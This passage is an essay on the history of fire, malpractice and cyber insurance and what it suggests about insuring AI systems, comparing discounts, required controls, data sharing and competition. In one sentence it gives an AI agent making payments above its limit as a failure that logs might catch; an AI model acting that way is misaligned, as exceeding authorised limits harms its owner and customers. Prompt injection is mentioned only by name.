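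The petition shows that by 1795, after Franklin's death, the company had concluded that it needed a law. This complicates the claim that AI insurers Trout and colleagues make in their essay on making AI secure, that Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis through market incentives rather than regulation.

Competition also led the Contributionship to abandon its refusal to insure houses with trees in front. Its policyholders had voted for the ban in 1784 because trees could feed a fire and get in the way of the hoses. Owners who liked their trees founded a rival insurer that year, known as the Green Tree. The Contributionship dropped the ban in 1810 and the extra deposit it had charged for trees in 1823.

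### The factory mutuals

According to Small State Big History, the Rhode Island textile manufacturer Zachariah Allen built a stone mill with heavy fire doors, a sprinkler system, a fire pump and a thick wall around the room where loose cotton was most likely to burn. When he asked for a lower premium, the insurer refused. Hagley, a museum and library of business history, reports that in 1835 rates were rising for every mill owner, whatever the mill's record.

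Allen and other careful owners responded by founding a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It accepted only factories it judged to be good risks and returned whatever premium was left at the end of the term. Because the refund depended on actual fire losses, nobody had to estimate in advance how much a fire door was worth. AI insurers still have to make such estimates for safety measures.

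*Our history*, published by FM, the modern successor to these companies, says that the mutuals championed the fire sprinkler after its introduction in 1874. But Atkinson (1900), who became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, writes in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* that automatic sprinklers had received "little or no attention" before then. Executives inspected the mills about once a year, usually a few weeks before a policy ran out. Two manufacturers had fitted sprinklers on their own initiative. Some of Atkinson's fellow insurers were sceptical of sprinklers, and two opposed them outright.

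Atkinson told them that sprinklers had to become a condition of cover, whatever the cost. More than half the work was done within ten years and all of it within twenty.

A discount alone would probably have persuaded mill owners to install fire protection much more slowly than the threat of losing cover altogether. In 1878 the Boston company collected $366,000 in premiums on $43 million of insurance, or about 85 cents per $100. Atkinson later put the cost of sprinklers at about 1 per cent of a property's value, and of pumps, pipes and hydrants at up to another 1.5 per cent. At these rates, the owner of a $100,000 mill would have spent up to $2,500 on protection and paid about $850 a year for insurance. A 25 per cent discount would have saved about $213 a year, so the full system would have taken nearly 12 years to pay for itself through lower premiums.

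The mutuals also gave advice that no mill could have worked out alone. When Atkinson's company tabulated the causes of its past fires, broken lanterns stood out. The inspectors could not find one safe lantern in use, and developing a cheap, safe one with a manufacturer took five years. Atkinson recalled no large loss since then that could reasonably be blamed on a lantern.

Overheated machinery was another common cause of fires, and the investigation traced it to lubricating oil. One lubricant lost 24 per cent of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees, filling the air with vapour that could catch fire. Atkinson told the makers that the company would warn its members against such oils. They threatened to sue, and he urged them to go ahead because the case would publicise the facts. A year later, the company wanted some of the dangerous oil for an experiment and could not find any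 on the market. Several members reported that they had saved more on lubricants in two years than their insurance cost, so the advice was worth following even without a premium discount.

Some owners installed fire hose only to satisfy insurance inspectors. Makers of unsafe hose advised customers to hang up the cheap kind for this purpose, and much of it proved worthless. The mutual insurers responded by testing hose and approving types that buyers could recognise. Counting hoses would not have revealed the problem, just as confirming that a chatbot has a filter doesn't show that the filter works.

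The mutuals chose their members, so their low losses can't be credited to prevention alone. Atkinson's first duty as president was to get rid of poor risks, and the company cancelled a large amount of insurance in two years. Paper mills are somewhat better evidence for prevention. Their losses had been far above average, so the company raised their rates and pressed owners to change the buildings. Over the next ten years it had no paper-mill loss above $5,000. But Atkinson was describing his own company's success, and some of the worst mills may have left the insurer.

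Atkinson admitted that the system could not safely cover the crowded parts of cities, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour.

### Underwriters Laboratories and its label

Electricity created a hazard that carpenters could not judge by looking. The organisers of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago installed miles of wire in its buildings, and the fire insurers considered refusing cover. They hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire.

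Merrill then persuaded two regional associations of fire insurers to support a permanent laboratory. It ran its first test on 24 March 1894, above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In 1895 it completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 the laboratory, by then called Underwriters Laboratories (UL), had an annual budget of $300,000 (Crawford and Goh, 2025, *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*). The insurers' national association paid much of the cost.

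Manufacturers also paid UL a fee to inspect their products, and could then use the UL label. The number of labels rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. Like AI auditors, UL took money from the companies it judged. Unlike them, it also depended in its early years on insurers, who would have to pay for the resulting fires if it approved a dangerous product.

The UL label spread without needing a discount, because shops and wholesale buyers came to expect it and insurers treated it as a sign that they could cover a product. Legislators never made UL certification itself compulsory, but the electrical codes now require builders to use sprinklers and certain materials listed by UL or another approved body.

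The arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects sparking in a damaged wire, shows how the steps connect. UL published a standard for it in late 1996, and the US electrical code required it in 1999. By then insurers no longer funded UL, and its influence worked through the code. Government engineers had estimated that the interrupters could prevent half or more of electrical fires. According to the Trout and colleagues report on AI agents, US homes had over 63,000 fires involving electrical failure in 1996 and about 46,000 in 2019, a fall of roughly 27 per cent. But a code for new wiring takes a long time to affect old houses, and other things changed in those 23 years, so the fall does not measure the standard's effect.

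### Codes that became law

In the crowded cities that the factory mutuals avoided, most insurers did little to reward safe building. In *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond history, the sociologist Marc Schneiberg explains that as long as insurers could keep premiums in proportion to losses, they "really didn't care" if losses were high, because they would just raise rates. Local agents colluded to fix those rates. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf complained that fire insurance had removed people's motive to prevent fires, an early form of the moral hazard argument.

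Insurers changed when raising rates became harder. In February 1904 a fire in Baltimore burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings. Two years later the San Francisco earthquake and fire wiped out all the underwriting profit that US insurers had made since 1860. Policyholders resisted the rate increases that followed, more states passed laws against price-fixing, and the factory mutuals competed for the best industrial customers.

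The insurers' association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, had published a model building law in 1891, and in 1905 it issued a full model building code that any city could adopt. It also sent a committee of experts to inspect 55 large cities, at a cost of $183,635. Crawford and Goh report that 43 of the cities spent a total of $5 million on fire defences within 18 months of the committee's first report. St Louis acted on 55 per cent of the recommendations within a year of its inspection.

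These figures are impressive, but Baltimore and San Francisco had just burned. Dalit Baranoff, a historian of fire insurance, told Rhodes that the insurers' code had been in the works for a long time and that the two fires made cities and states more willing to adopt it.

Some cities wrote building codes without waiting for insurers. Cleveland wrote its code in 1904, and within two years 29 other cities had based theirs on it, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Building Code of 1904*. But having a code did not guarantee safety. Baltimore had published one in 1859, but the International Code Council notes that the city had not updated it for years.

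Standards also took time, even when the need was obvious. Firefighters who came to Baltimore from Washington found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Staff at the government agency now called NIST surveyed hose couplings across the country, and in 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had founded, adopted a standard based on the results (NIST's *History*). A committee then worked for 17 years to establish a national standard, which became an official American Standard only in 1925 (NFPA Journal, 2021).

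Discounts for safer buildings became normal through a political bargain. In 1910 a committee of the New York legislature investigated the insurers' price-fixing. An insurance executive, Edward Beddall, told the committee that premiums would "go down quickly" if losses fell. The committee endorsed the insurers' associations, provided that they tied each rate to recorded features of the building and worked to prevent fires. Insurers could then share their loss data and offer a town lower rates in return for a building code or the demolition of a dangerous block. More than 20 states had accepted such associations by 1920 in exchange for public oversight.

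The bargain also eased the problem Abraham and Schwarcz see in competition, which is that rivals benefit from an insurer's safety work. American fire insurers overcame it partly by acting as a legal cartel under state supervision, an arrangement that few people who cite fire insurance as a model for AI propose.

### A discount for a whole town

The idea of grading a town's fire protection also dates from this period. *Fire Protection History-Part 200* (Schulte, 2013) reproduces a draft grading standard that a National Fire Protection Association committee presented in 1903. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also wrote the AI exclusions, now scores communities from 0 to 105.5 using its modern successor, the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule.

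The points come from four sources:

| What ISO examines | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Fire department, including staff, training and distance to the station | 50 |
| Water supply, including hydrants | 40 |
| Emergency communications | 10 |
| Prevention, public education and similar work | 5.5 |

Elsie Fire's *Classification Rating*, a page from a local fire district, gives the first three weights, and ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* gives the last. ISO also lowers the total if the fire department's and water supply's scores are far apart, because a good crew can do little without water. Prevention can earn only about a twentieth of the points, so a town's score depends mostly on how well it can put fires out.

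ISO turns the score into a class from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Some classes also have minimum requirements. For Classes 1 to 8, a town generally needs a water supply of at least 250 gallons a minute for two hours, or 30,000 gallons per fire, on top of its maximum daily use, according to a US Fire Administration training note, *Evaluating Water Supply for Public Protection Classification* (2015).

Each insurer then decides how to price each class, since ISO does not set premiums, according to its *How Does PPC Information Affect Individual Insurance Policies?* MTAS, a service that advises Tennessee towns, gives example prices in *Importance of Insurance Ratings*. The last column below shows the saving from moving up one class.

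| Class | Price of the same fire cover | Saving compared with the class below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 | – |
| 9 | $0.93 | 7% |
| 8 | $0.72 | 23% |
| 7 | $0.68 | 6% |
| 6 | $0.65 | 4% |
| 5 | $0.63 | 3% |
| 4 | $0.60 | 5% |
| 3 | $0.58 | 3% |
| 2 | $0.55 | 5% |
| 1 | $0.53 | 4% |

A home in the best class pays 47 per cent less than one in the worst, but almost half of that saving comes from the step between Class 9 and Class 8. Suppose a town has 4,000 homes and each pays $1,000 a year for fire insurance. Moving from Class 9 to Class 8 would save residents about $900,000 a year in total, while moving from Class 5 to Class 4 would save them about $190,000. If either move required a water main and extra firefighters costing $500,000 a year, the premium savings would cover that cost for the first move but not the second.

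Insurers typically won't cover homes in Class 10, the worst class, at all, according to the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Data and Charts* page. The modern system therefore combines a discount with refusal to insure, as the Contributionship did.

Rhodes reports that many cities improved their fire services after the inspections of the early 1900s, partly to lower their insurance rates. Evidence on whether towns do so today to get a better class comes mainly from the company that sells the ratings. In slides for Texas fire officials, Verisk (2019), ISO's parent company, says that many local officials use the classification in budgeting and to justify improvements. But officials who already want an improvement have reason to cite the rating even if it didn't affect their decision. Finding out whether it did would require comparing spending in towns close to a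 class boundary with spending in similar towns that had nothing to gain.

Verisk also claims a proven statistical link between better classes and lower property losses. That could be a selection effect, since richer towns may have both better fire departments and newer houses. Actuaries have found that the classes match actual losses less well among towns that already have fire protection.

Trout and colleagues' report recommends a similar rating schedule for AI agents. The closest counterpart to the town may be the company that supplies the underlying model. The premium for a business that rents the model would reflect the supplier's safety work, much as a household's premium reflects the state of its town's hydrants. But a small business has little say over a large AI developer, whereas residents can vote for a better water supply.

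### Safer buildings and the reason people built them

Building to a stricter code can greatly reduce losses even without a discount, so the effects of the code and the discount need separate evidence. The insurance industry's building research institute runs the FORTIFIED programme, which certifies homes that can withstand high winds. A study of Hurricane Sally, which struck Alabama in 2020, found that FORTIFIED construction had cut claim frequency by at least 55 per cent and the loss ratio by at least 51 per cent. Crawford and Goh estimate that the insurers would have saved between $99.9 million and $111.8 million if every home in the sample had met the standard.

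That is strong evidence that the roofs work, but it doesn't show that owners fitted them to get a discount. Alabama law requires insurers to give a discount to coastal homeowners who meet the standard, and an insurers' association in North Carolina helps coastal homeowners pay for the roof. Crawford and Goh observe that uptake is highest where the storms are worst and such incentives exist, so it is hard to separate the effect of the incentives from that of the storms.

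A wildfire destroyed over 90 per cent of Paradise, California, in 2018. The town council later wrote the same institute's wildfire standards into local rules. After that, in January 2025, Mercury became the first major insurer since the fire to offer new home policies there. The town had rebuilt about 2,600 homes by the time Crawford and Goh wrote, but Mercury had issued only 50 policies. The insurers had paid for the research behind the standards, but the council made compliance compulsory.

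The causes are even harder to separate over a longer period. Fires affected more than 750,000 US homes in 1980 and just over 350,000 in 2023. Crawford and Goh credit much of the improvement to codes and standards that grew out of the insurers' early work. Rhodes attributes the end of the great city fires to a longer list of causes, including owners' efforts to lower their rates, the replacement of open flames with electricity, building codes and better firefighting. The record gives fairly strong support to the claim that insurers paid for knowledge about fire safety and wrote rules that lasted, but much weaker support to the claim that lower premiums persuaded owners to follow those rules.

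### Anaesthesia, a precedent from liability insurance

Most proposals for AI rely on liability insurance, and the closest precedent from that kind of insurance comes from medicine. In the early 1980s, US insurers regarded anaesthetists as some of the riskiest doctors to cover.

In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which collected insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Reviewers read each file and used a standard form to record what had gone wrong. About a third of the 1,541 claims in one analysis involved breathing problems, and 85 per cent of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. An unconscious patient can run short of oxygen before anyone notices. A *pulse oximeter*, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, gives an early warning. The society adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1986 and soon added the oximeter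 to them.

Deaths from anaesthesia then fell from about two in 10,000 operations in the early 1980s to one in 200,000–300,000 by the late 1990s, according to the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical errors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier. The AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues says the project helped reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get.

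There are good reasons to doubt both how far the death rate fell and why. The early and late rates come from studies that counted deaths differently. In 2002, the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse found about one anaesthesia-related death in 13,000 operations at the hospitals he studied, at least 15 times the Institute of Medicine's figure. New drugs and better training were introduced in the same years. The society also issued its first monitoring standards when the project had barely begun, so the pooled claims cannot have been the only reason for them.

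Even the oximeter has not passed the most direct test, a randomised trial. A trial of 20,802 patients, published in 1993, found that staff with oximeters noticed many more episodes of low oxygen, but found no significant difference in deaths or overall complications. The trial was too small to settle whether oximeters reduce deaths from anaesthesia, because at a rate of two deaths per 10,000 operations, each group would have had only about two such deaths.

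These changes came about because insurers opened their files to the doctors' own society, which found the pattern and wrote the rule. The premium did not drive them. AI insurers could copy the first step at little expense by giving an outside body their closed claims with the customers' names removed.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Fire insurers had several advantages that helped them identify hazards, price them and get owners to act. Only some of these advantages apply to AI systems.

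| Condition | In fire insurance | For AI systems now |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is visible | A carpenter could measure a wall or find a missing trap door | Partly. An auditor can see which tools an agent may use, but not how the model will respond to every request |
| The technology is stable | Walls and pipes lasted for decades, though factory machinery changed faster | No. A supplier can replace the model within months |
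| Losses are frequent | Insurers saw enough fires to trace them to lanterns and oil | Partly. Small errors are common, but claims are few |
| Inspection is cheap | In 1752 a survey cost a quarter of the applicant's deposit | Partly. Automated tests are quick, but a full audit can cost as much as a small company's premium or more |
| The owner bears the loss | A mill owner lost the building and months of production | Partly. An agent can damage its owner's data, but much of the harm falls on customers and strangers |
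| Insurers share what they learn | Associations pooled loss data with the states' approval | No. AI insurers have no common claims database |

Anaesthesia suggests that the first condition is less strict than it looks. Doctors cannot see oxygen in the blood, but they could manage the risk of low oxygen once a cheap instrument displayed the level continuously. Logs and automatic tests may do the same for some AI failures, such as an agent making payments above its limit, but they will help less with false answers that sound right.

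The lack of stability is a harder problem because it changes whether a safeguard is worth buying. A mill owner could wait 12 years to recover the cost of pumps and sprinklers because they would last longer than that. The chatbot company in the earlier example would gain $30,000 a year from its controls through lower premiums and avoided losses. If the controls cost $60,000 to build, the company would recover that in two years. But if a new model forced it to rebuild them every year, it would lose $30,000 each time, even though its insurer had priced the discount correctly.

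## Cyber insurance: why discounts did less than expected

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI than fire insurance, because computer security changes much faster than mills and water mains. Here too, people hoped that discounts would encourage safer choices. In 2001 the security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would buy network security insurance, and that insurers would charge less for sensible choices such as replacing an insecure Windows system with a more secure version of Linux. A 2008 report for the European Union's network security agency added that buyers could use the discounts to compare products, because insurers would give the largest discounts for the products that worked best.

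The US government came to share this hope, and in October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why officials and companies thought insurers would do better than regulators. Insurers had the claims records, could reward the controls that worked, and renewed their policies every year, while a single regulation could take many years to pass.

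### What underwriters did instead

Woods and Moore compared the predictions with the evidence in their 2019 review, *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and drew on other researchers' studies of price filings, application forms and claims.

Insurers offered only small discounts. One underwriter said that holding a recognised security standard did not earn a "massive discount", and another said that keeping good logs earned far less than 10 per cent. The underwriters judged a company's security as a whole and could not put a figure on any single control. They also rewarded controls that companies already had. Woods and Moore compare this with cheap cinema tickets for students, which people don't see as an incentive to enter further education.

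Insurers rarely wrote security duties into their policies either. In the first case of its kind, Columbia Casualty refused to cover Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory settings in place and run software too old to receive security updates, contrary to what it had stated in its application. Many in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated the security terms out of the contract.

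Insurers also learned little from large attacks. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15 per cent said events such as WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world that year, had moderately or significantly affected their underwriting, while 45 per cent said such events had had no effect.

The exception was help after an attack, when insurers pay for lawyers and investigators. All nine underwriters agreed that this help reduces losses. Insurers can see the benefit in smaller claims, but nobody can identify the attacks that a better firewall prevented.

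### Why strict insurers lost business

Insurers had little data at first. California passed a law in 2002 that made companies disclose thefts of personal information, and other states followed, but companies could usually keep ransom attacks and espionage secret. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. Secrecy remains common. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey of cybersecurity leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in which 71 per cent said they might not report a breach. Woods and Moore found that most insurers were willing to pool their claims data, but the few that held most of it regarded it as a competitive advantage.

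Insurers also learned little about each applicant. They relied mainly on questionnaires, and large customers often skipped even those. Brokers arranged meetings or calls with several underwriters at once, and some of the underwriters' questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

An insurer that investigated a customer's security more thoroughly risked losing the customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has expected claims of $6,000 a year and that insurers add $4,000 for costs and profit. An insurer that sends a short form charges $10,000. A stricter rival spends another $2,000 on a technical assessment and insists on controls that cut expected claims to $4,500. It has to charge $10,500, and the customer must also pay for the controls.

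Brokers added to the pressure by steering applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding process, as Woods and Moore describe. A broker's commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so a broad policy with few duties for the customer earns the broker more than a cheap one with many. Payment card companies avoided this problem by writing one security standard together, so shops cannot switch to a laxer network. Insurers would probably break competition law if they agreed on a common standard.

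Woods and Moore raise a more basic objection, which would hold even without competition. Because an insurer covers only part of a loss, the company gains more from a security control than its insurer does, so a sensible company will already have bought any control worth having. Whether this is right depends on how much insurers cover. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance pays for only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach at an insured business. Pain and Romanosky give a figure of close to 70 per cent for smaller companies, and at that level a discount could still persuade customers to buy controls they would not otherwise buy.

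### Ransomware and the turn to required controls

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers did not expect the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The table combines loss ratios from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by the insurance brokers' magazine Leader's Edge (2026), with 2024 and 2025 figures from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026).

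| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65.5% | Rising steeply |
| 2022 | 44.6% | Still rising, by 15% in the last quarter |
| 2023 | 41.6% | Rising more slowly, by 3.6% in the second quarter |
| 2024 | 48.7% | Falling from the second quarter |
| 2025 | 53% | Falling |

During these years insurers moved from rewarding good security to requiring it. They began to insist on multi-factor authentication and *endpoint detection*, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. The invented example shows why being strict became worthwhile. If ransomware raises expected claims to $18,000 for a company without the controls and to $7,000 for one with them, the lax insurer now has to charge $22,000 and the strict one only $13,000. Many insurers would also rather not cover companies without the controls at any price.

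The loss ratio cannot show how much the controls helped. A price rise of about 47 per cent would have brought it down from 65.5 to 44.6 per cent even if claims had stayed the same, and many customers' prices had risen by far more.

Riedenstein credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, and dates their worries about cyber risk to the 2010s. Woods and Moore's interviews from the end of that decade fit this account poorly. Trout and colleagues think insurers acted too late. They argue that if reinsurers and market authorities had pressed for minimum requirements earlier, the controls might have spread in time to limit the surge in ransomware.

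### What happened when prices fell again

High prices attracted new insurers, and competition returned. In the first quarter of 2026, US cyber prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row. Hinton reports that in 2025 the number of claims rose by 20 per cent and premiums by only 3.5 per cent. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) attributes even that premium growth partly to the insurer Beazley moving a block of business from an offshore company to the United States.

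Cyber insurance prices are falling more slowly in the United States, where the broker Lockton reported a median fall of 0.5 per cent in early 2026. Lockton expects prices to be flat or slightly higher next (*Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*). In Asia, prices were still down 6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Marsh figures in The Business Times' *Singapore firms snap up cyber insurance, but coverage gaps persist* (2026).

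Most insurers seem to have kept their required controls through this period. National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate*, a law firm's note to clients from September 2026, reports that the overwhelming majority of insurers make cover conditional on some combination of multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection, backups that attackers cannot reach, a written response plan, vulnerability scans and limits on administrators' accounts. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes insurers' continued profits partly to their enforcement of security requirements.

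Other observers say insurers are becoming less disciplined. PLUS (2025), an association for the professional liability market, warned that many insurers were charging less than their own claims data justified and taking on more risk than they wanted. Global Reinsurance reports that DUAL, an underwriting business owned by the broker Howden, similarly found that competition had lowered prices and loosened terms.

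These accounts are compatible, because an insurer can lower its prices and broaden its cover while still requiring the same controls. S&P gives the example of broader cover for customers who lose business when a supplier is attacked. Insurers can also require multi-factor authentication without losing many customers once most already have it. But nobody has published a count of how often underwriters waive a requirement to win a customer.

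Keeping the old requirements may not be enough. Ransomware gangs have changed how they break into systems, according to *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (San Jose, 2026). Hinton cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers needed 2.3 years on average to exploit a newly found flaw in 2018 and now need about 10 hours, while policyholders fill out renewal forms only once a year. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Marsh attributes a significant number of them to attackers' use of AI.

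Some of the safest customers have moved away from commercial insurers. Reinsurance News quotes Fred Eslami of AM Best, who says that large companies with sophisticated security have for several years insured part or all of their cyber risk through insurers they own. Size is one reason, because only a large company can afford its own insurer. But the loss of these safer customers is also adverse selection, which accurate discounts should prevent.

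### What the evidence of success can show

Insurers and their supporters offer several kinds of evidence that cyber insurance has still raised security. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25 per cent, but that is the most a customer can get. The Lloyd's underwriters described much smaller discounts, and Ning's study of a US broker's policies found that security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums. Trout and colleagues also report premium cuts of 15 to 25 per cent for anaesthetists who adopted their profession's safety practices, but the anaesthetists' insurers could draw on pooled files of similar accidents, and cyber insurers had nothing comparable.

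Differences in loss ratios do not by themselves show that some insurers are better at making customers safer. In 2025 Berkshire Hathaway had a cyber loss ratio of 88 per cent, while Beazley's was 16 per cent and Starr's was below 4 per cent. But an insurer that charges twice as much for the same customers has half the loss ratio, and one very large claim can sharply raise the ratio in an otherwise good year. The business that Beazley moved to the United States may also have lowered its ratio, if the premiums arrived before the claims did. At-Bay, a young insurer built around technology, had a ratio of 73 per cent, so technical skill does not guarantee a low one. Convincing evidence would need to show the same insurers doing well year after year, with customers of similar size and at similar prices.

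In Germany, insured companies' losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250 per cent. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) attributes the difference to policyholders' greater awareness and the precautions that insurers require. However, Allianz sells cyber insurance, and the two figures measure different things. If a company has a policy limit of €1 million and its typical attack once cost €1 million but now costs €3.5 million, the economic damage has risen by 250 per cent and the insurer's payment has not risen, although the company is no safer. Part of the gap may therefore come from limits, exclusions and larger deductibles. Allianz also does not explain whether the 70 per cent refers to total payments or to the average company.

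Allianz's own claims look better. In the first half of 2025 the average cost of a claim fell by more than half, and large claims became about 30 per cent less frequent. Allianz attributes this to large companies detecting attacks early, and estimates that an attack that ends in stolen and locked data can cost 1,000 times as much as one caught at the start. Hinton cites less encouraging figures from Chubb. Among Chubb's customers with revenue of $1 billion or more, claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled to about $4.4 million. The expected cost per 100 policies therefore rose from about $33 million to $44 million. Better controls may be stopping ordinary attacks but not the most damaging ones.

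Surveys of buyers are the most direct evidence that insurers change what companies do. Besides the Sophos and Delinea surveys, Pain and Romanosky cite a poll by Howden in which 35 per cent of insured companies said their insurer's services had improved their ability to respond to attacks. Only 15 per cent of uninsured companies reported such an improvement. None of these surveys measures whether the products and services worked, and Howden, Sophos and Delinea all have a commercial interest in the results. In another survey, nearly a third of respondents did not know their policy came with free risk management services, which suggests insurers have less influence after the sale than before it.

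### Lawyers, ransoms and the case against repeating the experiment with AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to fail with AI for the same reasons. Companies have little reason to publicise their AI's mistakes, so insurers will see a small and unrepresentative set of incidents. Few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system, and customers and brokers will press them to keep examinations short. Experts agree on broad ideas such as audits and testing but not on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will therefore base premiums on a company's size and industry, and companies will learn that safety does not lower their premiums.

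One troubling argument concerns what insurers do after an incident. In US courts, companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential. If a lawyer runs the response to an attack and hires the investigators, the company can argue that the investigators' findings are part of that advice and refuse to give them to people who sue. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers came to dominate the response for this reason.

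Efforts to protect an investigation's findings under legal privilege can keep them from being written down. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* summarises interviews in which lawyers said they had tried to prevent reports that showed glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels. Pain and Romanosky add that investigators may avoid writing down the repairs they recommend. The company's engineers then lack a full account of what went wrong, and the insurer cannot record which control failed. Insurers would need that record to find out which safeguards deserve a discount.

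Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to limit liability in similar ways, by paying for lawyers or demanding safeguards that look good in court but do little to protect the people an AI system could harm.

Insurance may also encourage attackers. A company whose policy pays the ransom has less reason to refuse, and each payment makes further attacks more attractive. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, treat the question as open and cite other researchers who think that insurers have little practical power to increase or reduce ransomware. The trend in payments gives little support to the claim that insurance encourages attacks. The law firm's note cites an estimate that only 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025, a record low, although companies worldwide spent about $15 billion on cyber insurance that year. But better backups, police action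 and a growing reluctance to pay could have outweighed any encouragement from insurers.

### The reply

Trout answered Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026, accepting that questionnaires failed but arguing that cyber insurers have begun to replace them. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information, and they agree on controls such as multi-factor authentication. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable even with crude prices, which shows that company size and industry predict total losses well enough. But an insurer that predicts total losses well may still give customers no reason to improve their security.

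Ning's study suggests that the change was slow. In 2021 and 2022, companies' own answers to survey questions helped predict whether they obtained cover, but scores from outside scans did not. Those scores may be better at predicting claims, and smaller insurers may not have had access to them. The law firm's 2026 note describes insurers increasingly checking a customer's visible weaknesses before renewing a policy, so Trout may be right about the direction of the change.

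Adriko and Nurse tested a narrower claim, that insurers promote good practice through the questions they ask. They collected 68 application forms from 2016 to 2023 and compared the questions with ISO 27001, NIST's cybersecurity framework and Cyber Essentials. The forms covered a reasonable share of the recommended controls but left out many, especially those for governance and for recovery after an attack. An earlier study, which they set out to update, had examined 24 forms from 2008 to 2016. In those forms, insurers asked most about risks they would have to pay for, with questions on malicious software, backups and encryption. They asked less about secure configuration, even though using it to close off ways for attackers to get in is the kind of work associated with the fewest claims.

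This partly supports Schwarcz and Wolff. An insurer may follow up a form with a call, a visit or a scan, and Adriko and Nurse could see only the forms they found through a web search. A control in a published standard also may not be effective.

Trout and colleagues blame cyber insurance's troubles mainly on insurers' failure to cooperate. Insurers kept their data to themselves and used wording so varied that buyers could not compare policies. US law allows insurers to pool loss data, but they did not always do so, and the major ones formed a joint data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues give two reasons to expect AI insurers to share more data. AI changes quickly and old data soon loses its value, so insurers gain less by hoarding it. Also, unlike a record of a company's security flaws, a record of how often a chatbot gives false answers neither helps attackers nor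 exposes personal information.

Neither reason is conclusive. Data that loses its value in months is also worth less to the insurers that would share it, and companies would still have a reason to hide from plaintiffs how often their AI systems give false answers.

### Which failures carry over to AI

Competition between insurers is the problem that most clearly carries over from cyber insurance to AI, and both sides of the debate blame it for the weak effect of discounts. Once general insurers cover AI agents in ordinary technology policies, a vendor that dislikes AIUC's audit can go to them, as cyber customers went to the insurer with the shortest form. Reinsurers are best placed to prevent this. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which can set minimum controls for many insurers at once without an agreement between rivals. Trout and colleagues say reinsurers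 had this power in cyber insurance but allowed lax underwriting.

Secrecy is also a problem for AI insurance, and may be a worse one. A company that suffers a cyberattack loses money itself, which gives it some reason to find out what happened even if its lawyers would rather not know. When a chatbot harms a customer, the company may lose money only through the lawsuit, and a thorough investigation could increase that loss. Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout all want the law to require more disclosure. California now makes large AI developers report their risks and safeguards, but that law does not cover the much larger number of ordinary businesses that offer chatbots to their customers.

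The difficulty of inspection in cyber insurance applies only partly to AI. A large company's network mixes old and new machines, and an outside scan shows only its edge. An insurer can test a chatbot by sending it thousands of requests and counting the failures, though turning that count into a price remains hard. Cyber insurers had no test this direct when they started. Competition will again affect whether AI insurers pay for such testing, since a rival may offer cover without it.

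Adaptive attackers are a smaller problem for insurers of most AI products than for cyber insurers. Criminals study a company's defences and change their methods, which is why cyber insurers learned so little about ransomware from old claims. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, no attacker is trying to get past safeguards, and compensating the victims does not encourage more such errors. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this difference but doubt that it helps much, because AI systems change so fast. There is no such difference for prompt injection or deepfake fraud, where attackers adapt as ransomware gangs do.

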